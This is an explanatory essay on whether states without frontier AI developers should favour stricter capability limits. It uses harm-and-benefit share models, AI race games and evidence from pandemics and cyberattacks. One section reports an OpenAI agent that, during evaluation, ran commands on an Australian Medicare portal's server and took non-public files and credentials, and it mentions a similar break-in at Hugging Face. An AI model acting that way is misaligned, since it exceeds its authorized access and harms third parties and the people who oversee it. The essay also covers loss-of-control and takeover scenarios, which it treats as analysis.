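# Unequal exposure to AI risks and benefits as a reason for stricter capability limits

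## The argument and the states it is about

In AI governance, the argument from unequal exposure is that countries without a company that trains the most capable AI systems should want tighter limits on dangerous capabilities than countries that have one. Most countries have no such company. A catastrophe that began with one of these systems could still reach them, while most of the profit, tax revenue and strategic advantage would stay where the developers are.

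A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A *developer state* hosts companies or agencies that train frontier models, and a *non-developer state* hosts none, whether it is rich or poor. *Middle powers* are states such as Canada, Japan, India and Brazil, which have real economic or diplomatic weight and no frontier developer, or at most one that trails the leaders. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

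1. A catastrophe from a frontier model would cross borders and harm people in states that had no part in building it.
2. The gains from more capable models go mainly to developer states.
3. Each government, in choosing which limit to favour, weighs the gains and losses of its own population.
4. So non-developer states should prefer stricter capability limits than developer states do.

When a capability limit is loosened slightly, more capable models come into use, bringing some extra income and some extra risk. A government that considers only its own population will accept the change as long as its people's extra income outweighs their extra risk. A non-developer state that gets little of the income but a full share of the risk will want to stop sooner. A state's preferred limit therefore depends on the ratio of its *harm share* (the fraction of the world's expected catastrophic harm that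 falls on it) to its *benefit share* (the fraction of the world's gains from more capable AI that it receives). On this argument, a small country with 1 per cent of each has no reason to be stricter than a large one with 40 per cent of each.

The conclusion is only comparative. Both kinds of state could want very loose limits, or very tight ones, and the ordering would still hold. There is also an unlisted assumption, that tighter limits cost something. If a limit removed risk and delayed nothing of value, every government would want it and exposure would make no difference. And premise 3 does more work than it seems to. Governments that counted foreigners' gains and losses equally with their citizens', and agreed about the probabilities, would all pick the same limit wherever the developers happened to be. (In practice governments disagree about the probabilities too, but unequal exposure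 does not explain that disagreement.)

### Externalities at two levels

Economists call a cost or benefit an *externality* when it falls on people who do not decide on the activity that causes it, as when a factory pollutes a river. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies, which capture large private gains without bearing the full social cost. Its list of externalities includes catastrophic risk, meaning high-impact, irreversible damage from loss of control over AI systems or from severe misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem as a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. They say companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or falls on third parties.

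A national government can correct much of this within its borders. It can tax the factory, regulate it or make it compensate the people downstream. If the river flows into another country, the government has far less reason to act, because the people downstream do not vote in its elections or pay its taxes. The argument from unequal exposure is about this international case, with the developer state as a whole in the factory's position. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) included both parts of this argument, stating that advanced AI may create negative externalities on a global scale and that the geopolitical benefits of developing it may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately.

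Externalities can also be good. If a frontier model helps a laboratory in Boston find a drug that patients in Nairobi later buy cheaply, the patients benefit from work they had no say in. The more common such benefits are, the weaker premise 2 becomes.

### What a capability limit looks like

A *capability limit* is a level of dangerous AI capability that developers may not pass, or may pass only under set conditions. Company documents usually call it a threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and defines a threshold as the point at which a specific capability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. Identifying such levels is also a core component of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

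One of these limits took effect in 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

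Reaching the threshold did not stop OpenAI from releasing models of this kind. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released another model with a Critical rating, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. So this limit is a condition on how the company handles a capability, and a government that wants a tighter limit might want a lower threshold or stricter conditions above it, not necessarily a ban.

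OpenAI also writes the limit, applies it and can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, complains that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set some kind of threshold but share no benchmark, so each decides for itself. A private firm under another country's laws therefore decides how much of this risk is run by the citizens of states such as Kenya or Canada.

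### Which states host the developers

On current figures, only the United States and China clearly count as developer states. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 95 models from 2025 as "notable" for their performance, historical significance or citations. The United States produced 50 of them and China 30. South Korea produced five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. OpenAI alone released 19, about twice as many as those last five places combined.

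These counts are rough and probably overstate how many countries have frontier models. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author on the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries. "Notable" is also a wider category than "frontier", and can include a university model that other researchers cite heavily.

Computing capacity, the stock of specialised chips on which developers train and run their models, is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker that draws on customs records, estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves some 18 per cent for every other country. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, put the American share of the performance of the world's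 large AI chip clusters at about three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. That estimate covers working clusters, while the tracker covers the destination of chips, so the difference between 15 and 10 per cent is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

AI chips may also be located in a different country from the company that owns them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity in November 2026, and a third of the capacity usable for training the most advanced models. Much of the rented hardware is in Southeast Asia.

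Malaysia earns something from hosting data centres, but the US government can decide who uses them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of American chip export rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the country as on track to become the world's third-largest for data centres by 2026. Yet the companies that train frontier models in such buildings are foreign, and so are the chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for supplying chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a very small cluster.

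### The borderline cases

A developer's headquarters, researchers and chips are often in different countries. This makes five countries hard to classify.

The United Kingdom is probably the most awkward case. Google DeepMind has its head office in London and does some of the world's leading AI research there, but it belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI's count by organisation lists its work under Google. British researchers earn salaries that the British treasury taxes, while the parent company in California keeps the profits and has the final say over what to release.

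France has its own AI developer, Mistral, and CSIS names the country with China, the United Kingdom and the United States as a place where leading AI research happens. However, Epoch AI describes France, Germany and Japan as marginal in computing capacity among the countries with large AI clusters. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that France and Germany announced a joint Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to look for breakthroughs. Because the initiative is an effort to reach the frontier, it is some evidence that neither government thinks its country is already there.

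Judged by notable models, South Korea has the best claim outside the two leaders. LG AI Research released four in 2025. Another Korean company, Naver, is among the twelve developers with frontier safety policies on METR's list, as are Canada's Cohere and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. A safety policy shows that a company expects dangerous capabilities to become its concern, but it does not show that its models have them. The Emirates' AI ambitions also depend on getting more chips, and therefore on American export decisions.

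It seems best to treat all five as near-frontier middle powers, to which the argument applies less strongly than to, say, Kenya or Peru. Hosting a developer matters to the argument in two ways. It affects how much of the gain a state keeps, though a state can keep a good deal without hosting one. Taiwan, for example, is home to TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Hosting can also give a state authority over the developer. The American government has this authority and used it in June 2026 to order foreign access to two Anthropic models cut off. The British government has much less authority over a Google subsidiary, and most governments have none over any frontier developer.

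### Who makes the argument

The premises are easier to find in print than the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues supply the first when they write that developers build AI systems in one jurisdiction and deploy them in others, so harm may occur far from where a system was trained, and that without strong coordination countries will find it harder to deal with "cross-border externalities". They come close to the third when they observe that countries may trade off safety measures against domestic AI capabilities, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures. They do not draw the conclusion, because their report makes no policy recommendations. They also describe drawbacks of international coordination, including constraints on sovereignty and slow negotiations.

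The first two premises appear together in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Winter-Levy (2026), writing with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, describes foreign governments as afraid of missing the benefits of advanced AI while still bearing the brunt of its harms, which is almost exactly what unequal exposure means. But their advice is mostly about getting a larger share of the benefits. They advise middle powers to look for points in the AI supply chain where others depend on them, and to use that leverage to secure access to the best models. They also separate middle powers deep inside the supply chain from those that are mainly exposed to AI's effects, and premise 2 fits the exposed ones much better.

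A government in this position can either try to reduce the harm, which is the purpose of a stricter limit, or try to increase its own share of the gains. If it succeeds in increasing its share, it has less reason to want the limit.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, spoke at an event in Ottawa in June 2026. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports him saying that countries like Canada have potentially "a lot to gain, but also a lot to lose", above all if someone uses advanced AI unsafely, maliciously or to dominate them economically. He also called safety the only way to truly reap the benefits. This view favors strict limits more than the four-step argument does, because it denies that safety and benefits conflict in the long run. If he is right, developer states have the same reason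 to be careful, and the contrast between the two groups shrinks. His worry about economic domination also differs from the worry about catastrophe, because a safe model can still leave Canada poorer relative to the United States.

### Interest, preference and justification

People who discuss unequal exposure often conflate three claims: that non-developer states would *gain* from stricter limits, that their governments *want* them, and that the limits *ought* to be stricter. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true when the others are false.

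Whether a state would gain is a question about its interest, not its government's opinion. The answer depends on who would suffer in a catastrophe, how far the benefits spread, how rich the country is and how it weighs the future against the present.

The evidence of what governments want is in their laws, votes and negotiating positions, and so far it fits the argument poorly. ECFR reported in February 2026 that most middle powers had little interest in AI governance and regulation and put innovation first, citing Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch model. This finding is limited because it mostly concerns domestic rules. A government could keep its own rules light to attract investment and still welcome a strict limit on laboratories in California or Hangzhou. Weak governments may also stay quiet because they expect to be ignored. One policy adviser at the Ottawa event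 said, according to BetaKit, that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in the development of AI capabilities. A government's silence therefore does not settle what it would choose. Still, the fact that a limit would serve a government's interests does not show that the government wants one.

Self-interest alone does not justify a stricter limit. If governments look after their own people, non-developer states will favour strict limits and developer states lax ones, and as self-interest the two preferences have equal standing. Anyone who wants the strict preference to prevail has to give a reason that does not depend on whose preference it is, such as a right not to have grave risks imposed from outside, or a smaller total of expected harm. Reasons like these require counting the effects on other people too, including Americans and Chinese who would lose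 income under the limit and patients elsewhere who would wait longer for a drug. A person could accept that non-developer states want a stricter limit and would gain from it, and still think it wrong to impose because it would do the world more harm than good.

One can also favour stricter limits without appealing to unequal shares, as Miailhe does in The Korea Times. He cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years, and calls for a slowdown and later for binding rules. Extinction would affect developer states as much as any others, so his case would be just as strong if every country had a company like OpenAI.

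## How unequal shares of harm and benefit move a state's preferred limit

Governments could agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, how much damage it would do and what more capable models are worth, and still prefer different limits, because the gains and harms would reach their populations in different proportions. A small model can show how much their preferred limits would differ for this reason alone.

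This section treats capability as a single quantity, with one limit that applies to everyone. Raising capability brings the world some gain and some expected harm, which is the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by its probability. Each state receives a fixed fraction of the gain and suffers a fixed fraction of the harm. A government that looks after only its own people prefers the limit at which a further increase would bring them as much harm as gain.

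In symbols, let A be the capability level, B(A) the world's total gain at that level and H(A) the world's expected harm, both in the same units. A state with benefit share β and harm share λ picks the A that maximises

βB(A) − λH(A).

At the maximum, one more small step changes nothing, so βB′(A) = λH′(A), or

B′(A) = (λ/β) H′(A).

Here B′ and H′ are the extra gain and the extra harm from that small step. The condition marks a maximum only if harm grows relative to gain as capability rises. If very capable models made the world safer, for example, a state might want to stop immediately or never stop.

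For the world as a whole, both shares equal 1 and the condition is B′ = H′. The same condition holds for any state with equal shares, whatever its size, because multiplying both shares by ten multiplies the state's payoff by ten at every capability level and doesn't move the peak. A state whose harm share is twice its benefit share prefers a lower limit, because it acts as if every unit of harm were twice as bad. A larger state may push harder for its preferred limit because it has more to gain from getting it.

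Counting deaths and income in one unit hides a lot, including how a country's income affects the risk it should accept. The economist Charles Jones addresses this effect in his condition for trading growth against risk.

### An example with two blocs

In an invented example, capability A brings the world a benefit of B = 100A and a harm of H = 50A². Each extra unit of capability adds 100 units of benefit, while the harm it adds, 100A, rises with A. The two are equal at A = 1, which is the best limit for the world. A state that receives a share β of the benefit and bears a share λ of the harm prefers the limit at which 100β = 100λA, so its preferred limit is A = β/λ.

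Suppose a developer bloc gets 60 per cent of the benefit and 25 per cent of the harm, while the rest of the world gets 40 per cent of the benefit and 75 per cent of the harm. The developer bloc picks a limit of 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, which is above the best limit for the world as a whole. The rest of the world picks 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53, which is below it.

| Limit | Net gain, developer bloc | Net gain, the rest | Net gain, world |
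|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 (the rest's choice) | 28.4 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| 1 (the world's best) | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 2.4 (the developer bloc's choice) | 72 | −120 | −48 |

If the limit is set where the developer bloc prefers, other states lose so much that the world would be better off with no AI at all. The limit that other states prefer also causes losses, mostly for the developers, which matters for whether anyone should impose it.

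The stricter bloc is not always closer to A = 1, the limit that minimises the world's loss in this example, because each bloc's distance from it depends on the shares used in the table. If the developer bloc had 90 per cent of the benefit and 75 per cent of the harm, it would pick 1.2 and the rest would pick 0.4. The world would then lose 2 units under the developer bloc's limit and 18 under the stricter one.

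"The rest" is also an average across different states. Suppose that it includes a group of supply-chain states, such as Taiwan, that receives 25 per cent of the world's benefit and suffers 15 per cent of the harm. That leaves everyone else with 15 per cent of the benefit and 60 per cent of the harm. The supply-chain states would pick a limit of about 1.7, which is laxer than the one that is best for the world, and the others would pick 0.25, though neither group hosts a frontier developer. Because the shares add up to one, if a developer bloc has a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, the remaining states taken together must have a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, but this need not be true of each state.

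### Why the next step matters and not AI as a whole

At their preferred limit of 0.53, the rest have received about 21 units of gain for about 11 units of harm. AI has been good for them, but they still want to stop because the next small step would bring as much harm as gain, and the step after it would bring more harm than gain. So even solid evidence that AI has made Kenya better off does not show that Kenya should want the next, more capable model. Conversely, a country that has gained almost nothing so far could still favour the next step if it produced a cheap malaria vaccine.

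Fixed shares are a simplification for the same reason. A state's preferred limit depends on its share of the *next* step's gain and harm, which could be quite different from its share of everything so far. Chatbots and translation tools reach anyone with a phone. A model that finds security flaws for a small group of vetted customers probably does much less at first for countries without such customers, although they would be exposed if someone stole it. The two blocs' preferred limits will diverge more than their past gains suggest if later steps are more like the security model, and will converge if the gains from later steps spread more easily.

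### The company's externality and the state's

The same formula applies to a company. If a developer captures 10 per cent of the world's gain and bears 1 per cent of the harm, its preferred limit is 10, far above the 2.4 that its bloc prefers. A government that regulates the company in its own population's interest lowers the limit from 10 to 2.4. It has no reason of its own to lower the limit further to 1, because the people who would benefit live elsewhere.

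Most writing on AI regulation is about the first gap. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a US government approval system for frontier models, treats it as a market failure that can be fixed mainly by direct government regulation. That seems right about the company, but even an American regulator that worked perfectly would set the limit that suits Americans.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that share the risk of a disaster, and assume that a company loses only its future profit if one happens. They add in a footnote that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies took losses to society into account. A developer government does take some of those losses into account, since part of the harm falls on its voters. This weakens the argument from unequal exposure, because it gives a developer state its own reason for restraint,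 which grows with its share of the harm. If the developer bloc in the example bore 50 per cent of the harm instead of 25, it would pick a limit of 1.2.

Governments may not fully count this harm. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that seeing AI as an arms race leads Washington and Beijing to say they support responsible AI while they delay or weaken concrete constraints. A government that gave the harm to its own people only half its proper weight would act as if its harm share were 12.5 per cent and pick a limit of 4.8. The two blocs' chosen limits would then be much further apart than their interests justify, and a good part of the gap would arise because governments in the developer states were failing their own people. The remedy for that part is domestic politics, and American citizens would want it as much as anyone.

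Non-developer states cannot reduce their share of the harm much by regulating well at home. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that even states with robust rules remain exposed through shared infrastructure, supply chains and data flows. It also identifies countries with weak rules or little technical capacity as possible sources of failures and misuse that spread abroad. The two-bloc model leaves out these spillovers. A non-developer state that lets criminals run stolen models imposes an externality of its own, and a limit on frontier capability addresses only part of it.

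### When harm jumps at a known level

In the example, harm rises smoothly, so even a small difference in shares always produces a difference in limits. Suppose instead that models are harmless below a capability level of 2 and that expected harm is 1,000 units at level 2 and above. Gains are still 100A, and capability cannot pass 5 during the period the limit covers.

Raising the limit from 2 to 5 would bring the developer bloc 60 per cent of 300 units of benefit, or 180, but its share of the harm would be 250. The rest would gain 120 and suffer 750. Both blocs therefore prefer a limit just below 2, even though their shares of harm and benefit are very unequal.

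The agreement depends on the size of the jump. The developer bloc stops only if the jump is larger than 720 units, while 160 is enough for the rest. If the jump is 500, the developers want to go on to 5 and the rest want to stay below 2, which is a wider disagreement than in the smooth case. (The two cut-offs are 300 times each bloc's β/λ, so the ratio has not gone away.)

The agreement also depends on everyone knowing where the jump is. If governments know only that it lies between 1 and 3, and think higher levels steadily more likely, expected harm begins to climb at 1. With a jump of 1,000 units, the developer bloc would then stop at about 1.5 and the rest at about 1.1. This uncertainty probably describes the present better than a known jump does. Developers currently choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, without a common benchmark, which suggests that nobody knows where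 the jump is.

Competition can defeat the agreement even when the edge is known. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, there is no risk until the leading company's capability passes a safety threshold, when the risk may jump. Safety research raises the threshold at a steady speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can develop. Each company can race at full speed, pause or do anything in between. Its profit grows with its own capability at a rate a and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate b.

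Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, keeping pace with safety is not an equilibrium, because either company would do better by racing ahead. Above 1, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing regardless is not. In between, both are equilibria, so what each company does depends on what it expects of the other. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down and lets a committed racer catch up earns slightly less than one that races from the start (0.3396 against 0.3448, as a multiple of its initial profit flow). Both companies would be better off if both kept pace with safety, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Restraint also becomes harder if rivals can see a company's deployed models but not its internal ones.

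The authors think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. In that case, a sharp and well-known danger would unite developer and non-developer states only if it were large and each developer state expected the other to stop.

### When the ratios are equal

Two blocs also agree if each one's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If one bloc has 60 per cent of both and the other has 40 per cent of both, each will pick A = 1, the limit that is best for the world, even if neither cares about foreigners.

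Governments can bring states' preferred limits closer together by sharing the gains from AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports the idea that distributing AI resources and technology could persuade states that are not at the frontier to join an agreement. In the example, moving 15 percentage points of the world's benefit from the developer bloc to the rest of the world would lower the developers' preferred limit from 2.4 to 1.8 and raise the rest of the world's from 0.53 to 0.73. Moving 35 points would bring both limits to 1.

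If the transfer gives the rest a share of what new models earn, each step in capability becomes worth more to them and they want a looser limit. A fixed payment for signing doesn't change the value of the next step, so their preferred limit stays at 0.53. A developer government that wanted support for faster development should therefore offer a share. One that wanted signatures on a strict treaty could offer a fixed sum without weakening the other side's interest in a strict limit.

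### What models of AI races add

In the formula, each government chooses a limit for the whole world. In practice, the American government chooses for American companies and the Chinese government for Chinese ones, and each has to consider what the other will do.

This can remove the harm share from the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe costs every player the same and the winner takes nearly all of the gain. When a player compares moving first with letting its rival move first, the cost of catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. Greater catastrophic risk therefore doesn't deter the players, and it enlarges what the paper calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which they deploy despite a negative expected result. On this account, the developer bloc in the example would overshoot both 1 and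 its own preferred 2.4, and Americans and Chinese would have much the same reason as Kenyans to want an agreed limit.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on whether self-interest could lead states to stop developing superintelligence, contains the published model closest to one with unequal national stakes. The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides whether to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for safety, which carries no such risk but makes winning less likely. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W through spill-overs, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C.

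C measures the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning, so it plays a role similar to the ratio of harm to benefit in the formula above. The two states share the same C, however, and differ only in their chances of winning. Suppose the frontrunner has a 73 per cent chance of winning on equal terms, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's settings. Under the paper's formulas, the frontrunner will pause alongside a pausing rival once C reaches about 0.4, but the laggard will do so only once C reaches about 2.8. If C were 1, meaning that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, the laggard would race against a pausing frontrunner. The frontrunner would then race too, because it needs a C of about 4.3 to pause while its rival races.

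So the state with the poorer prospects is the less cautious of the two, the opposite of what one might expect from the simple share model. A laggard with some chance of winning gains a lot from the next step if that step takes it past the leader. A state's preferred limit may therefore not tighten steadily as the state falls further behind. The leader may be fairly lax, a close pursuer laxer still, and a state with no chance of winning the strictest. The limits preferred by near-frontier middle powers would depend heavily on whether their governments believed they could catch up.

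Other work suggests that this depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard cuts corners on a risky technology only if it is close to the leader and the two are bitter adversaries; otherwise it holds back. France or South Korea, behind a friendly American leader, would then have little reason to gamble, and China would have more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which a disaster affects all states, and concludes that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

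Shared harm cancels out of a state's calculation only if the danger is the same whoever wins. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses and still wins builds superintelligence safely, so its restraint lowers the risk for everyone and the size of the catastrophe stays in the calculation. Which assumption is more realistic depends on whether one country's caution makes the world any safer while another country races. Caution may not help if the losing country can always go on to build its own unsafe system. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility among their model's limitations, because they assume that the race ends with the first success.

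None of these papers works out what a state that cannot race would want. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a formal model of the most important nations, with numbers for their beliefs about risk and benefit, but gives a qualitative discussion instead and assumes that the signatories have similar beliefs about the economic benefits. Roussel and colleagues leave games with more players to future work.

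Their payoffs can be extended to a bystander, however. A state with no chance of winning gets 1 − W if the winner paused for safety and 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C if the winner raced. The first is always larger, so the bystander wants both racers to pause however mild the catastrophe would be. This result comes too easily, because a pause in this model postpones nothing. Somebody still builds superintelligence, and the spill-overs arrive in full. If a pause halved the bystander's spill-overs and W were 0.7, the bystander would favour the pause only if C exceeded 0.7. If W were 0.2, so that most of the gain spread to the losers, C would have to exceed about 1.9.

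## Who would bear the harm of an AI catastrophe

The two-bloc example used made-up shares of harm. A real state's share depends on the kind of catastrophe, because a pandemic, a cyberattack and domination by a foreign power would hurt different people. The natural benchmark is a state's share of world population, which would equal its share of the harm if a catastrophe harmed every person equally. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, leaving about 79 per cent in non-developer states.

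On these figures, even if all of the harm fell on non-developer states, their joint share of it would be only 1.27 times their share of population. A single country could bear several times its population share, but only if other countries bore less than theirs. The developer states' joint share of the harm could fall from 21 per cent to zero.

### Extinction and lasting loss of control

If AI systems escaped human control and killed everyone, each state would lose its whole population, so each state's λ would equal its share of world population. Much the same would be true if people survived but permanently lost the power to decide their own future.

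The equality depends on measuring harm in lives lost. If harm were measured in years of life lost, Kenya would bear somewhat more than its population share, because its median age is about 20 while Japan's is nearly 50. Longer Japanese lives offset part of that difference. If harm were measured in lost income, the United States would bear about a quarter of it.

If harm is counted in lives, the two developer states would also bear unequal shares of the harm from extinction. China's share would be about four times the American share, so China would need about four times the American share of the benefits to want an equally lax limit.

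### Pandemics

Someone might use a frontier model to create a pathogen or make an existing one more dangerous. The resulting pandemic would probably kill the most people in places where hospitals are few and vaccines arrive late, and evidence from past pandemics partly supports this.

Christopher Murray and colleagues found in *The Lancet* in 2006 that death rates in the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 varied more than thirtyfold between countries, and that income per head explained much of the variation. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, roughly 96 per cent of them in poorer countries, which then had about four-fifths of the world's people.

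Covid-19 followed a less clear pattern. In 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years.

| Countries by income | Share of excess deaths (%) | Share of world population (%, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Upper-middle | 28 | 32 |
| Lower-middle | 53 | 43 |
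| Low | 4 | 9 |

Lower-middle-income countries had about 1.2 times their population share of excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic. The poorest countries had less than half of their share, probably because their populations are young and Covid-19 mostly killed old people. Many of them also lack complete death records, so WHO had to model their figures. The United States had about 930,000 excess deaths, 6 per cent of the total, despite its wealth and laboratories. Peru had about 290,000, between four and five times its population share. China's estimate was close to zero, but the period covered ended before its large wave of late 2022.

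An engineered pathogen might kill many young people. The 1918 virus killed many young adults, and in a similar pandemic a country such as Kenya would lose the protection that its young population gave it against Covid-19 in 2020. So λ probably exceeds population share for many low- and middle-income states in a severe pandemic, though Covid-19 suggests that a country's income is not a reliable guide.

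### Cyberattacks and unequal defences

A country with few connected computers has less for an attacker to break. NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, struck Ukraine in June 2017 and then spread through company networks to other countries. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired* cites an official's estimate that it wiped a tenth of Ukraine's computers, and a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The largest company loss he lists, $870 million, was at Merck, an American drug maker. Ukraine and some of the world's most digitised economies suffered out of proportion to their size, while countries with few connected computers lost little.

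More capable AI may weaken this protection. An attacker who has to pay skilled people for every intrusion will choose rich targets, but one who can run another copy of a model for a few dollars has less reason to skip poor ones. The worst placed are probably countries that have moved their payments, hospital records and electricity grids online without the staff to defend them.

Defenders can use the same models, if they can get them. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* describes this group as mostly based in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the partners found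 more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the added countries. Eight are in Europe, and the other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete. Anthropic's way of choosing partners favours large systems. NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few systems in a small state could affect that many.

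Access to the model is a poor measure of protection, however. When a partner repairs a widely used operating system or browser, a hospital in Nairobi that installs updates gets the repair too. Hospitals gain least if they run old software that nobody maintains or local software that no partner examines. Access can also end abruptly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that after the American order in June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs.

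### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during internal training and evaluation in the United States. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

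Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public files.

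The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened individual patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's first notice to Australia reported no evidence of access to credentials (passwords and similar keys), but by late September, Anews reports, the company included them among the things the model had accessed.

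Australia's government learned of the breach very late. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. It waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email an address for security tips from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" during those 29 days. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, noticed the email after almost 36 hours, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened and nine days after OpenAI's email.

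In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have handled its response better. It also promised tighter network restrictions and a task force with independent Australian experts.

The Australian case shows that a model can cause harm abroad before anyone sells it there. The case is too small to show how a catastrophe's harm would be divided, and OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a private AI platform, so foreign governments were not their only victims. Australia could ban an unsafe AI product from its market, but a ban would not have stopped this agent. Although Australia has a capable signals intelligence agency, it learned of the breach from the company. A pathogen or a self-spreading program could do most of its damage in much less than 92 days. Late warnings would increase the share of harm borne by countries other than the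 developer's own if the developer's government heard sooner, but the Australian case alone cannot establish that it would.

Compensation could even out some of the harm, but foreign victims may struggle to get it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes uncertainty over which country's courts and laws apply, and warns that relying on private insurance would favour people in countries with well-developed insurance markets. The losses from the largest disasters could exceed what any single company or state can pay.

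### A race between superpowers

War and domination would come from rivalry between states. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, models what governments would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI development. Its central assumption is that AI systems take over the main work of AI research. The country whose AI is best at improving AI then pulls steadily further ahead and can turn its lead into overwhelming military power. Superpowers that expect this will race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

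The authors expect the race to end in one of three ways:

- One superpower wins and gains permanent dominance over every other state.
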